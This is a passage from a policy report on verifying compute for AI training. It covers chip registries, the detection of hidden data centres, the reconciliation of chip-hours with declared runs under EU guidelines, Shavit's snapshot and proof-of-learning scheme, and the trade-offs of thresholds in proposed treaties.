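The case for monitoring chip production is strong for chips that have not been made yet, but much weaker for existing chips that were never recorded. If a company bought 10,000 H100s through a reseller in 2023 and the invoices are gone, monitoring TSMC today will not show where those chips went. But the chips still need 10 MW of power and the cooling to match, so an inspector may be able to find the building without any record of them. Inspectors may be able to find smuggled chips the same way when the paper trail ends at a false address. Such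 searches matter because Epoch has located only a small part of the existing stock.

Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement would benefit from both methods. They think monitoring data centres may be enough on its own where the regulator expects little resistance, as with domestic rules. They would rely mainly on chips for agreements between rival governments.

#### Combining the two

Baker distinguishes between catching chips on their way to an undeclared site and finding them after they arrive. If one method fails, the other may still work. For example, a forged invoice can mislead an inspector who tracks chip shipments, but it does not hide the site's cooling towers.

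Searchers can also use chip records to estimate how many undeclared chips to look for. Suppose makers' records show 200,000 H100s delivered to a country, while owners there declare 180,000. If the other 20,000 are running in one place, they need about 20 MW, and satellite analysts have a good chance of finding the site. If analysts check every candidate site above 10 MW and find nothing, the chips may be spread across smaller sites, in storage, abroad or well hidden. Investigators would then probably learn more from the last recorded buyers than from more satellite images.

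The search can also start from a building. If analysts find an undeclared 20 MW site in a country whose chip accounts balance, it could be a bitcoin mine or contain chips that never entered the accounts. An inspector who gets inside can tell which, and can use the serial numbers of any AI chips to trace them to the makers' records, and possibly to find other chips from the same sellers.

Some undeclared chips may be inside a declared data centre, where satellites can't detect them. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the site's actual power use with what its declared chips should need. A site with 5,000 declared H100s should need about 6 MW. If its meter steadily shows 8 MW, the extra 2 MW could supply about 1,700 more. The check works poorly in buildings that mix old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary servers, because their expected power use is uncertain. Baker proposes that inspectors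 also compare the building with its declared design and look for chips in areas that supposedly have none.

Most leads will be ambiguous, and Baker and colleagues suggest responding in stages. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site, and only later demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown. For a suspicious 10 MW building, the explanation might be an electricity contract in the name of a paper mill. If the government lets them in, the inspectors could check that with one visit.

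How long inspectors must search depends on the chip records. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors need to find hidden capacity only once, when an agreement begins, if every new chip enters a monitored site. The remaining unrecorded chips would then age and fail without replacement. If smugglers continue to divert new chips, their buyers can keep filling hidden sites, so inspectors have to keep searching.

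## Can reported training runs be reconciled with the chips that ran them?

Even if inspectors have found every data centre in a country and matched every chip to the registry, an owner could still use some of those chips for an undeclared training run. To notice this, a regulator has to compare the declared runs with the computing time that the registered chips could have supplied. This requires converting each run's FLOP into chip-hours, and honest conversions can differ by more than the size of a run that a company must report by law.

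### Two ways to calculate a run's compute

The European Commission (2025) describes two methods in its guidelines for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. One starts from the model. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. When the model makes a prediction, each of its parameters (mostly weights) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which brings the total to about 6 FLOP:

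training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The other method starts from the hardware, as in the earlier examples:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, to try both. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

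Meta also reported using 30.84 million H100-hours, with a utilisation of 38% to 43%. At 40%, the hardware method gives:

30.84 × 10⁶ h × 3,600 s/h × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second result is 17% higher. The two would agree if utilisation had averaged 34%, which is plausible. Meta's range probably describes utilisation while training was running smoothly, whereas the total hours may include restarts after failures and some later fine-tuning. Digital Magazin's *Neu* quotes an estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from RTR, the Austrian regulator, but this adds little evidence if RTR used the same formula.

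The 17% comes to about 4.5 million H100-hours, which could supply 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about two-thirds of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The two methods' estimates can differ much more than this. The Commission's guidelines estimate training compute for eight unnamed models, six from their parameters and two from their hardware. One of the hardware-based estimates is for a language model with 1 billion parameters, which took 370,000 H100-hours. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission puts the total at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The parameter-based formula would give that total only if the model had been trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as for any other language model on the list. Either the chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or the hours included other work, such as running a larger model for the small one to imitate.

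The formula based on parameters is also easy to misapply to newer designs, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, entering the full trillion overstates its compute twentyfold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025) discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex designs and the need for standard methods. The study is part of the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre.

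### What counts under the EU guidelines

A provider checking whether its model passes 10²⁵ FLOP should, as a general rule, count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The European Commission gives examples on both sides:

| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Any training that directly adjusts the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
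| Training other models whose weights the provider merges into this one or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation, where a model learns from another's outputs | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers | No |

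The activities in the last five rows still use chips, so a provider can report its run exactly as the Commission asks and leave a large part of its hardware use unexplained.

There is no separate rule for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores and learns from the better attempts. The compute used to adjust the parameters clearly counts. The compute used to generate the attempts, including discarded ones, seems to count too, by analogy with private synthetic data. It is less clear whether a provider should count the compute used to run a helper model that scores the attempts, since the exclusion covers only the helper's training.

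Counting only training compute can leave out most of the total. Suppose a developer generates ten attempts at each problem, all of the same length, and trains on one. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on a token takes about 6. For each token in the chosen attempt, the developer therefore spends about 20 FLOP per parameter on generation and 6 on training. If it counted only the training, it would report about 23% of the total (6 ÷ 26).

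#### Later changes to a model

If the original provider keeps training its model, before or after release, the European Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to its total. A different company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The Commission calls this threshold indicative, which leaves some room for judgement.

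A third of Llama's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is nearly 1.3 × 10²⁵. By this test, a company could spend 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on modifying Llama without becoming a provider, although a new model trained with that much compute would require a notification. If the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit falls to a third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. A regulator who compares runs with chips may therefore find no report of a modification below the limit, even though it was legitimate and used a large amount of compute.

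#### The 30% margin

Providers can use any estimation method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%. They report the estimate to two significant figures and describe how they reached it. If a provider reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.7 to 4.9 × 10²⁵, a margin of 1.1 × 10²⁵ on either side, which is larger than the threshold.

This tolerance is reasonable for deciding whether a model is far above 10²⁵ FLOP, but too loose to show whether the same chips also performed a second, undeclared run. The reported figure may also be a forecast, because providers have to estimate their compute before the main training run starts.

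Bit length also complicates reconciliation, because providers must count all operations equally whatever their bit length. An H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so at equal utilisation, a developer that uses 8-bit numbers needs about half as many chip-hours for the same number of FLOP. A run registry would therefore have to record the bit length as well as the total FLOP.

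The guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They do not appear to have changed in 2026. In May, the download page for the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the version of 18 July 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the publication date as 18 July 2026, probably an error for 2025. The AI Act itself changed in July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools, none of which affects how to count compute.

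Outsiders can seldom repeat the Llama calculation for a leading proprietary model. Digital Magazin notes that the circulating figures for models like GPT-4 and Gemini are estimates, because their developers have not officially published exact ones. It is unclear whether any developer has published exact figures for a frontier model released in 2026.

### The chip-hour account

Once a regulator has the declared runs, it can set up an account for each owner, much like the material balance for chips:

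hours available = declared training + serving users + idle time + unexplained

A company with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. Suppose it declares one run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the regulator converts at 40% utilisation:

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training | 11.1 | 51.4% |
| Serving users | 6.5 | 30.1% |
| Idle or under repair | 2.4 | 11.1% |
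| Unexplained | 1.6 | 7.4% |
| Available | 21.6 | 100% |

The unexplained hours could have performed:

1.6 × 10⁶ h × 3,600 s/h × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is slightly less than Google used for PaLM in 2022 and about a quarter of the EU threshold. A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 6.9 million chip-hours, which is almost a third of what this company's chips could supply but only 0.32% of what 1 million H100s could supply. The account is therefore fairly good for detecting a threshold-size run at a small company, but not at one of the largest cloud companies, where an ordinary bookkeeping error could be larger than the run.

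The declared training line is also sensitive to utilisation. If the run achieved 35% instead of 40%, it took 12.7 million chip-hours, which accounts for the whole gap. A company with something to hide could claim that its software was inefficient, so the regulator needs some way to test that claim.

The hours spent serving users are similarly hard to verify. Inspectors could compare them with customers' bills and the number of tokens the company produced, but a model waiting for requests may occupy its chips while using them only lightly. The company would also need to declare the experiments and evaluations that the EU excludes from a run's total, or those hours would all end up in the last row. That entry could be very large at a developer like OpenAI, which used more compute for experiments than for final training runs in 2024.

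### Snapshots and training transcripts

The account so far depends on the owner's description of what its chips did. Shavit proposed in 2023 that the chips themselves should keep evidence, which inspectors could match to declared runs. His scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The moments have to be random, or the owner could load false weights just beforehand.
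2. The firmware computes a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to reproduce from different data. It stores the hash on the chip or sends it to a server that the inspector trusts. The owner keeps the copy.
3. The developer saves a training transcript for each run. This contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights at regular intervals.
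4. An inspector picks chips at random, checks them for tampering and reads the hashes. For each one, the developer has to produce a transcript of a run that would have resulted in those weights.

A single snapshot is enough to connect a chip to a training run. In Shavit's example, each chip records one every ten days on average, so a chip that trains for 30 days has a 95% chance of recording at least one. Inspectors would have to examine about 770 chips a year at a company with 100,000 H100s to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. The calculation strictly applies to runs that reach twice the compute limit, because a snapshot from before the limit can't show that the developer continued past it.

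Shavit also estimated how many inspectors the whole world would need. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Those 10 million chips would equal 30 million H100s. The world had probably passed that level by September 2026 if sales kept growing at their earlier rate.

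#### What the scheme assumes

The scheme depends on a nearly complete chip registry. The chips must run only approved firmware, and any physical tampering must leave traces that an inspector can see. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Shavit also assumes that large training runs will continue to need specialised chips.

A harder problem is that firmware cannot easily tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until somebody solves this, Shavit would exempt a fraction of each owner's chips from logging. Inspectors could then conclude only that the owner had broken no rule on the monitored chips. The chip-hour account would need a separate line for the exempt chips, which would be an obvious place to hide a run.

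The scheme also works only if the developer cannot forge a convincing transcript. To make forgery harder, Shavit suggests having the chip log a hash of the developer's settings and data at the start of training, which commits the developer to them. The developer cannot know in advance which weights a later snapshot will capture, so it cannot prepare a false history that leads to them. This suits ordinary training on a fixed dataset, but it is not obvious how to extend it to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of the data during the run.

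### Re-running part of the work

Repeating a whole training run to test its transcript would take as much computation as the original. Shavit therefore builds on "proof of learning", a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021. The inspector picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, the inspector loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training steps between the two and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The match need only be close, since small differences in the hardware's arithmetic accumulate even when everyone is honest.

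Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and the inspector re-runs 10, using 1% of the original compute. The inspector has an 89% chance of picking at least one false segment if the developer falsified 200, but only a 1% chance if it falsified one. These figures assume that a false segment always fails the test, which is optimistic, since later researchers found ways to fool the original version of the method.

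Jia and colleagues wanted to stop a thief from claiming somebody else's model. A regulator has a harder problem, because a developer that hides a run has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the run cost. Shavit leaves a provably secure test as an open problem. He thinks inspectors could meanwhile keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a cheat wouldn't know which forgery would pass.

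A re-run could also help check the utilisation the company reports. If the company claims 35% and the inspector's chips reach 40% on the same segments, the company has to explain the difference. The comparison would be fair only if the inspector's cluster resembled the original one, since chips in a large cluster spend more time waiting for each other.

#### Keeping the data secret

Developers will not want to hand over their data and weights, so in Shavit's design the inspector at first receives only hashes, which reveal nothing useful. The full transcript later goes into a trusted cluster, a group of chips that both sides have checked and that has no outside connection. The cluster checks the transcript against the earlier hashes, re-runs the chosen segments and reports whether they passed.

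Building such a cluster could be difficult, particularly for rival governments that distrust each other's chips. Storing checkpoints adds to the cost, as each may take up terabytes. Shavit expects developers to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one.

Companies could try parts of this before any law requires it. Shavit suggests that they publish hashed transcripts of their large runs and help one another verify them. This would show whether the method works on real training runs, though it would not rule out undisclosed ones.

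### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues place snapshots and re-running in a wider set of six "layers". They think that any one layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that using several would guard against the failure of any one. They limit the scheme to uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, partly so that inspectors have no reason to look at smaller projects.

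| Layer | How it could check a run | Protection of trade secrets | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | The chip logs traces of its work | Confidential analysis of the logs | Some features are common, but their security against governments is unsolved |
| Network taps | Devices intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | Both sides vet the devices and restrict what they can pass on | Not stress-tested; the strongest version needs new hardware around the chip |
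| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate total compute, and secured chips re-run declared work | Trusted clusters | Not stress-tested; needs new analysis methods and probably new sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report false or missing declarations | Reports are narrow in scope and not public | Ready to introduce |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Depends on limits to the questions | Established practice |
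| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Little, since the target does not consent | Established practice |

The first three layers would give inspectors technical evidence of what the chips computed, but none of them is yet reliable against a determined cheat. A regulator starting today would therefore have reasonable access to witnesses but very few ways to check their accounts against the chips.

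The sensor layer is closest to the chip-hour account. Suppose the company with 10,000 H100s secretly trained a model during 1.6 million of the chip-hours it reported as idle. A busy H100 draws roughly 0.6 kilowatts more than an idle one, so the chips would have used about 960 megawatt-hours more than expected, or 4% to 5% of what a 10 MW site uses in 90 days. A good electricity meter can easily measure that difference, but the expected figure is uncertain because power use varies with the model and the software. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's best utilisation and power use among the unsolved research problems.

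Power readings are also of limited use for telling training from serving, because both can keep a chip busy. Network taps may work better, since Shavit notes that running a finished model requires much less communication between chips than training one. If a company reports that 1,000 chips are serving users but the taps record them constantly exchanging large updates, the report is probably wrong. Inspectors would still need software that can reliably recognise training when the company is trying to disguise it, which is another open problem on Baker and colleagues' list.

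### Mislabelled, split and rented runs

Reinforcement learning makes false reports of how chips were used easier to defend. While a model generates attempts at a task, its chips do much the same work as when it answers customers. A developer could report millions of chip-hours spent on these attempts as serving users, and the traffic between the chips would look about right. Customers' bills are probably a better check, since no customer pays for these attempts, but they will not help if the developer also offers its model for free.

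A developer could also split a run, reporting one run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP as four runs of 7.5 × 10²⁴, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. The chip-hours would still balance, but all four entries would be below 10²⁵. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that an inspector can regenerate from a short seed number. But honest developers often start from an existing model, for example when they fine-tune it. A registry could allow this if each entry named the model it started from and included that model's compute. On paper, the EU's counting rule already requires a provider to include the compute behind any weights it builds on.

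When a developer trains a model on rented chips, either the developer or the cloud company could report the run. Suppose a developer rents 2,000 H100s from each of two cloud companies for 90 days and uses all 4,000 to train one model. Each company supplies 4.3 million chip-hours, enough for about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Together they supply 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, but neither has reason to suspect this from its own share. The run may appear in the registry three times if the developer and both cloud companies register it, and it will be missing if each leaves registration to the others.

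A cloud company knows from its bills which chips a customer rented and for how long, but usually not what the chips computed. The developer knows what it trained but may never learn the chips' serial numbers. A workable rule would require the developer to register the run and get a reference number, which each cloud company would attach to the chip-hours it supplies. The regulator could add up the chip-hours under that number and compare the total with the FLOP the developer declared. Chip-hours without a number would go into the cloud company's unexplained row until it or its customer accounted for them.

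## What does a registration threshold leave out?

A regulator can compare training runs with chips only where both must be reported, and most reporting requirements start at a minimum size. A chip owner or developer just below that size can legally report nothing. How much compute this leaves out depends on where the threshold is set and what it measures.

### Four quantities a rule can count

A threshold on total FLOP applies to a training run. Thresholds on speed, chip count or TPP apply to hardware, whatever it computes.

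| Threshold on | When an inspector can check it | Example, in H100s | What stays below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP | Estimate before training, confirmation during or after | 10²⁵ FLOP: 3,200 H100s for 90 days | Smaller runs; chips that serve users or stand idle |
| Speed (FLOP/s) | Before training | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s: 1,000 H100s | Small clusters that run for a long time |
| Number of chips | Before training | 1,000 chips: 315 to 2,500 H100-equivalents | Small numbers of very fast chips |
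| TPP | Before sale, from the invoice and data sheet | 12 million TPP: 758 H100s | Small clusters that run for a long time |

A developer can estimate a training run's total FLOP in advance because it has to budget for the run, but an inspector can confirm the figure only as the run proceeds. A developer that stops a run at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP can also resume it later.

Counting chips is easiest for the inspector, but a fixed count allows more unregistered computing power with every new chip generation. The table's low figure is for Nvidia's old A100s, and the high figure is for the Blackwell chips in its GB200 system. A speed threshold avoids this problem but has to specify a bit length, which TPP already takes into account.

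None of these measures includes memory or the links between chips, which also limit training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* considers both and finds them too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger, though useful in later checks. Scher and colleagues do include memory in their proposed treaty, which would cover any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power or chip memory (1,280 gigabytes).

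To compare a hardware threshold with a threshold on runs, we have to assume how long the hardware runs. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s in two years and 758 H100s in one year could perform:

16 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 6.3 × 10⁷ s ≈ 4 × 10²³ FLOP

758 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ s ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

A site just under the US licence trigger could therefore reach the EU's threshold for models in about a year. If it trained with 8-bit arithmetic, which the EU counts like any other, it would need only about 190 days. The two rules have different purposes, so they need not match. But a registry that used the US figure as its minimum site size would omit that site.

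### Limits in the proposed treaties

Koopmanschap and Barten looked for thresholds in eight proposals for international agreements and found numerical ones in four: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the treaty by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

| Proposal | Monitoring or licence required above | Prohibited above |
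|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP; 16 H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | No figure | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) |

The strictest proposed ban on training starts at a thousandth of the compute at which the loosest does. The proposals also differ in how far their limits on hardware help enforce their limits on training. Under Aguirre's proposal, the largest legal cluster could reach the prohibited 10²⁷ FLOP in about nine and a half months, so inspectors would have to monitor what it does. Under Miotti and colleagues' proposal, the largest legal cluster would need almost eight years to reach the prohibited amount, so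 the hardware limit would largely enforce the training ban.

#### Why 16 H100s?

Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building an AI much smarter than humans, which they think could cause human extinction. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider setting the threshold too high far worse than setting it too low. They chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models trained with less to be safe with current algorithms, with some margin for algorithms to improve.

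The lower limit on further training addresses models that already exist. By one count, 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released the weights of many of these, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, though it could still stop anyone from improving them with another large training run.

Models trained with 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to do that much computation, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross the threshold by accident. The same chips would need two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP. These times assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which together make the chips two and a half times as fast as this report otherwise assumes.

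An owner just below the hardware limit could use unmonitored chips to pass the limit for monitored runs in a week. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think runs of that size pose little risk. They describe all their numbers as guesses that need further study, and say the hardware limit might have to fall to 8 H100s.

#### A looser limit

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also aims to stop dangerous training, but gives 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling. It argues for limiting compute because testers can look only for dangers they have thought of, and only once a model has been trained. Compute is an objective quantity that regulators can limit before the model exists, and existing laws already use it. This is a good argument for counting FLOP, but it gives no reason to choose 10²⁵ over 10²⁴.

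### The argument over compute thresholds

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds as an initial filter, an easy way to pick out the models worth examining. Capability tests and risk assessments would then determine which safeguards a developer needs. Similarly, the EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there to assess their risks, and the assessment covers much more than the number of users.

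Compute suits this purpose because developers can calculate it before training, and cloud companies can check it without seeing the data or the model's design. It is also hard to game, because a developer that cuts its training compute normally gets a weaker model. By contrast, a developer could train a capable model to do badly on a test. A threshold also spares small companies, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the computing for a run cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million at 10²⁶.

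Compute is a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to make it more capable, and more capability tends to make it more dangerous, but each of these links is loose. Regulators have been advised against using "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms, because there is no agreed way to measure it.

Sara Hooker disputes those links in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In passages quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, she says it is very unclear how risk depends on compute, and she expects the relationship to keep changing. She calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail". For example, a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get similar abilities with much less compute.

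Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of a threshold, which is to select models for further testing. It can select some harmless models, since the later tests will clear them. They also expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust the threshold.

This reply works well for harmless models above the threshold but less well for dangerous ones below it, because nobody tests a model that the filter has already removed. For a run registry, leaving out a dangerous model is also the worse error, since a missing entry may be impossible to reconstruct years later, while an unnecessary one only gives a developer some extra paperwork. Hooker's objection is weaker against a chip registry, because its entries remain true whatever the chips turn out to be capable of.

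### What has changed since 2024

#### Less compute for the same ability

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over two years a developer could use 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. They also list two models that were close to the frontier in 2025 but well below the EU's threshold: DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴. This is fairly strong evidence for Hooker's view.

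Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. That is nearly two years of average progress, and a regulator would have had little warning.

The same trend gives developers a reason not to spend years on a single training run using a small cluster. Suppose a run would take two years on the available chips. If the developer waits a year and then uses methods that need a third of the compute, the run takes eight months and ends four months sooner. If methods improve threefold each year, a developer can finish any run longer than about 11 months sooner by delaying its start. A regulator setting a hardware threshold could therefore reasonably assume that runs last no more than a year, provided developers can expect to learn of the better methods.

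#### More training after the main run

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the large initial run in which a model learns from a general dataset. They estimated that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. But they also cited estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

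The 1% figure is probably out of date for models trained with reinforcement learning. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The difference suggests that the additional training for R1 added far more than 1%, but both figures are too heavily rounded to show how much.

Leaving out later training could change which models a registry records. A model that used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and the same amount for reinforcement learning would be below 10²⁵ FLOP by Heim and Koessler's count and above it by the EU's.

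#### More compute for each answer

A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a threshold could become as powerful as those above it this way. This approach has limits, since a model as old as GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its usual compute.

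A regulator could add the compute a model uses to answer questions to the total, but the same model would then be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. The paper suggests that a second, smaller threshold alongside 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training might help. Thresholds on speed, chip count and total processing performance (TPP) already cover the hardware that answers questions, because they apply whatever the chips are doing, and this is a good reason not to rely only on a registry of training runs.

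### How many models will pass?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed each threshold. They assume that the compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year and that 30% to 40% of it goes into training models for release. They then divide this training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median totals, with 90% intervals in brackets.

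| By the end of | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

When the paper was written, in April 2025, the actual counts were about 30 above 10²⁵ FLOP and 2 above 10²⁶. The method also reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023 within its 90% intervals, but this is a weak test because the method was fitted to data from the same years.

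A run registry would probably need more entries than the table suggests. The forecast relies on a database of notable models, so it misses obscure ones. It also leaves out unreleased models and later modifications by other companies. But some of the models it counts will never be sold in Europe, and the EU's duty to notify does not cover those.

A registry could manage even 306 models, but examining each one closely is far more work, and Kumar and Manning worry that the growth could strain regulators and burden too many developers. Falling prices will increase the number of developers. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If that continues, their $7 million run will cost less than $2 million by the end of 2028.

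### What a lower threshold costs

Lowering a hardware threshold brings more of the world's compute into the registry but also adds many small owners. The table uses invented shares of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025. It assumes that owners of more than 10,000 declare 99% of their chips, owners of 1,000 to 10,000 declare 90%, and owners of 100 to 1,000 declare 60%.

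| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Owners who must register | Share of world compute they hold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 80% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 92% | 90% |
| 100 | 5,200 | 97% | 93% |

The first reduction in the threshold adds 1,000 owners and 11 percentage points of coverage, while the second adds 4,000 owners and only 3 points. A team that can make 400 visits a year would visit each owner twice a year at the highest threshold, but only once every 13 years at the lowest.

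Lowering the threshold lets the registry record more of the world's compute, but owners fail to declare a larger share of the chips they should. That share rises from about 1% at the highest threshold to about 4% at the lowest, and the number of chips missing in breach of the rules grows from about 160,000 H100-equivalents to 800,000. A regulator can then no longer treat every omission as a serious sign of cheating, because most will come from small owners who forgot to declare their chips or never knew they had to.

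Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to cost more as a threshold falls, because more people own enough chips to break the rules. They think tracking new chips from the factory would still work at low thresholds, but searching for hidden sites would not. A regulator could therefore ask chipmakers to report every chip they sell and ask only larger owners for regular reports. If a small owner kept buying chips, the regulator could see from the chipmakers' reports when that owner passed the threshold.

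Scher and colleagues mention a way to reach a low threshold in stages. Governments would have 10 days to bring data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring, another 30 days for those above 10,000, and so on. Inspectors could start with sites that are easy to find, but a government that wanted to hide smaller ones would have more time to do it.

### Changing the number

A regulator that wants to keep covering models of the same ability has to lower its threshold as algorithms improve. At a threefold improvement each year, Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single H100 in about two and a half years. Home computers would eventually exceed the threshold, and Scher and colleagues think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible. They therefore want their proposed treaty to restrict research on better algorithms as well, which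 most governments would probably find much harder to accept than a registry.

A regulator that wants a steady workload has to raise the threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP would cover 27 models at the end of 2028, about as many as 10²⁵ covered at the end of 2024. They also consider a relative threshold, which would cover every new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest so far. They forecast that this would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But the regulator would have to know how much compute the largest run used, which its developer may keep secret. A model that needed registration one year might also not need it the next, only because a competitor had trained a model with more compute.

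The two aims conflict less if the law separates registration from the heavier duties. A regulator could keep requiring a short form for every run above 10²⁵ FLOP, or lower that figure, while raising the threshold for safety tests. The registry would then still have an entry for any smaller registered model that later turned out to be dangerous.

Somebody also has to decide when to change the threshold. Heim and Koessler recommend a review at least every couple of months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes an expert panel that would adjust the threshold when a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a council led by the United States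 and China approved it.

#### Adding up sites and owners

Training spread over many small sites weakens any threshold that applies to each site separately. The American remote-access rule therefore counts linked data centres together. Scher and colleagues go further and treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together, or are in servers whose links exceed 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than a home internet connection. Owners would also break the treaty by splitting up a cluster, or moving chips between sites, to stay below the limit.

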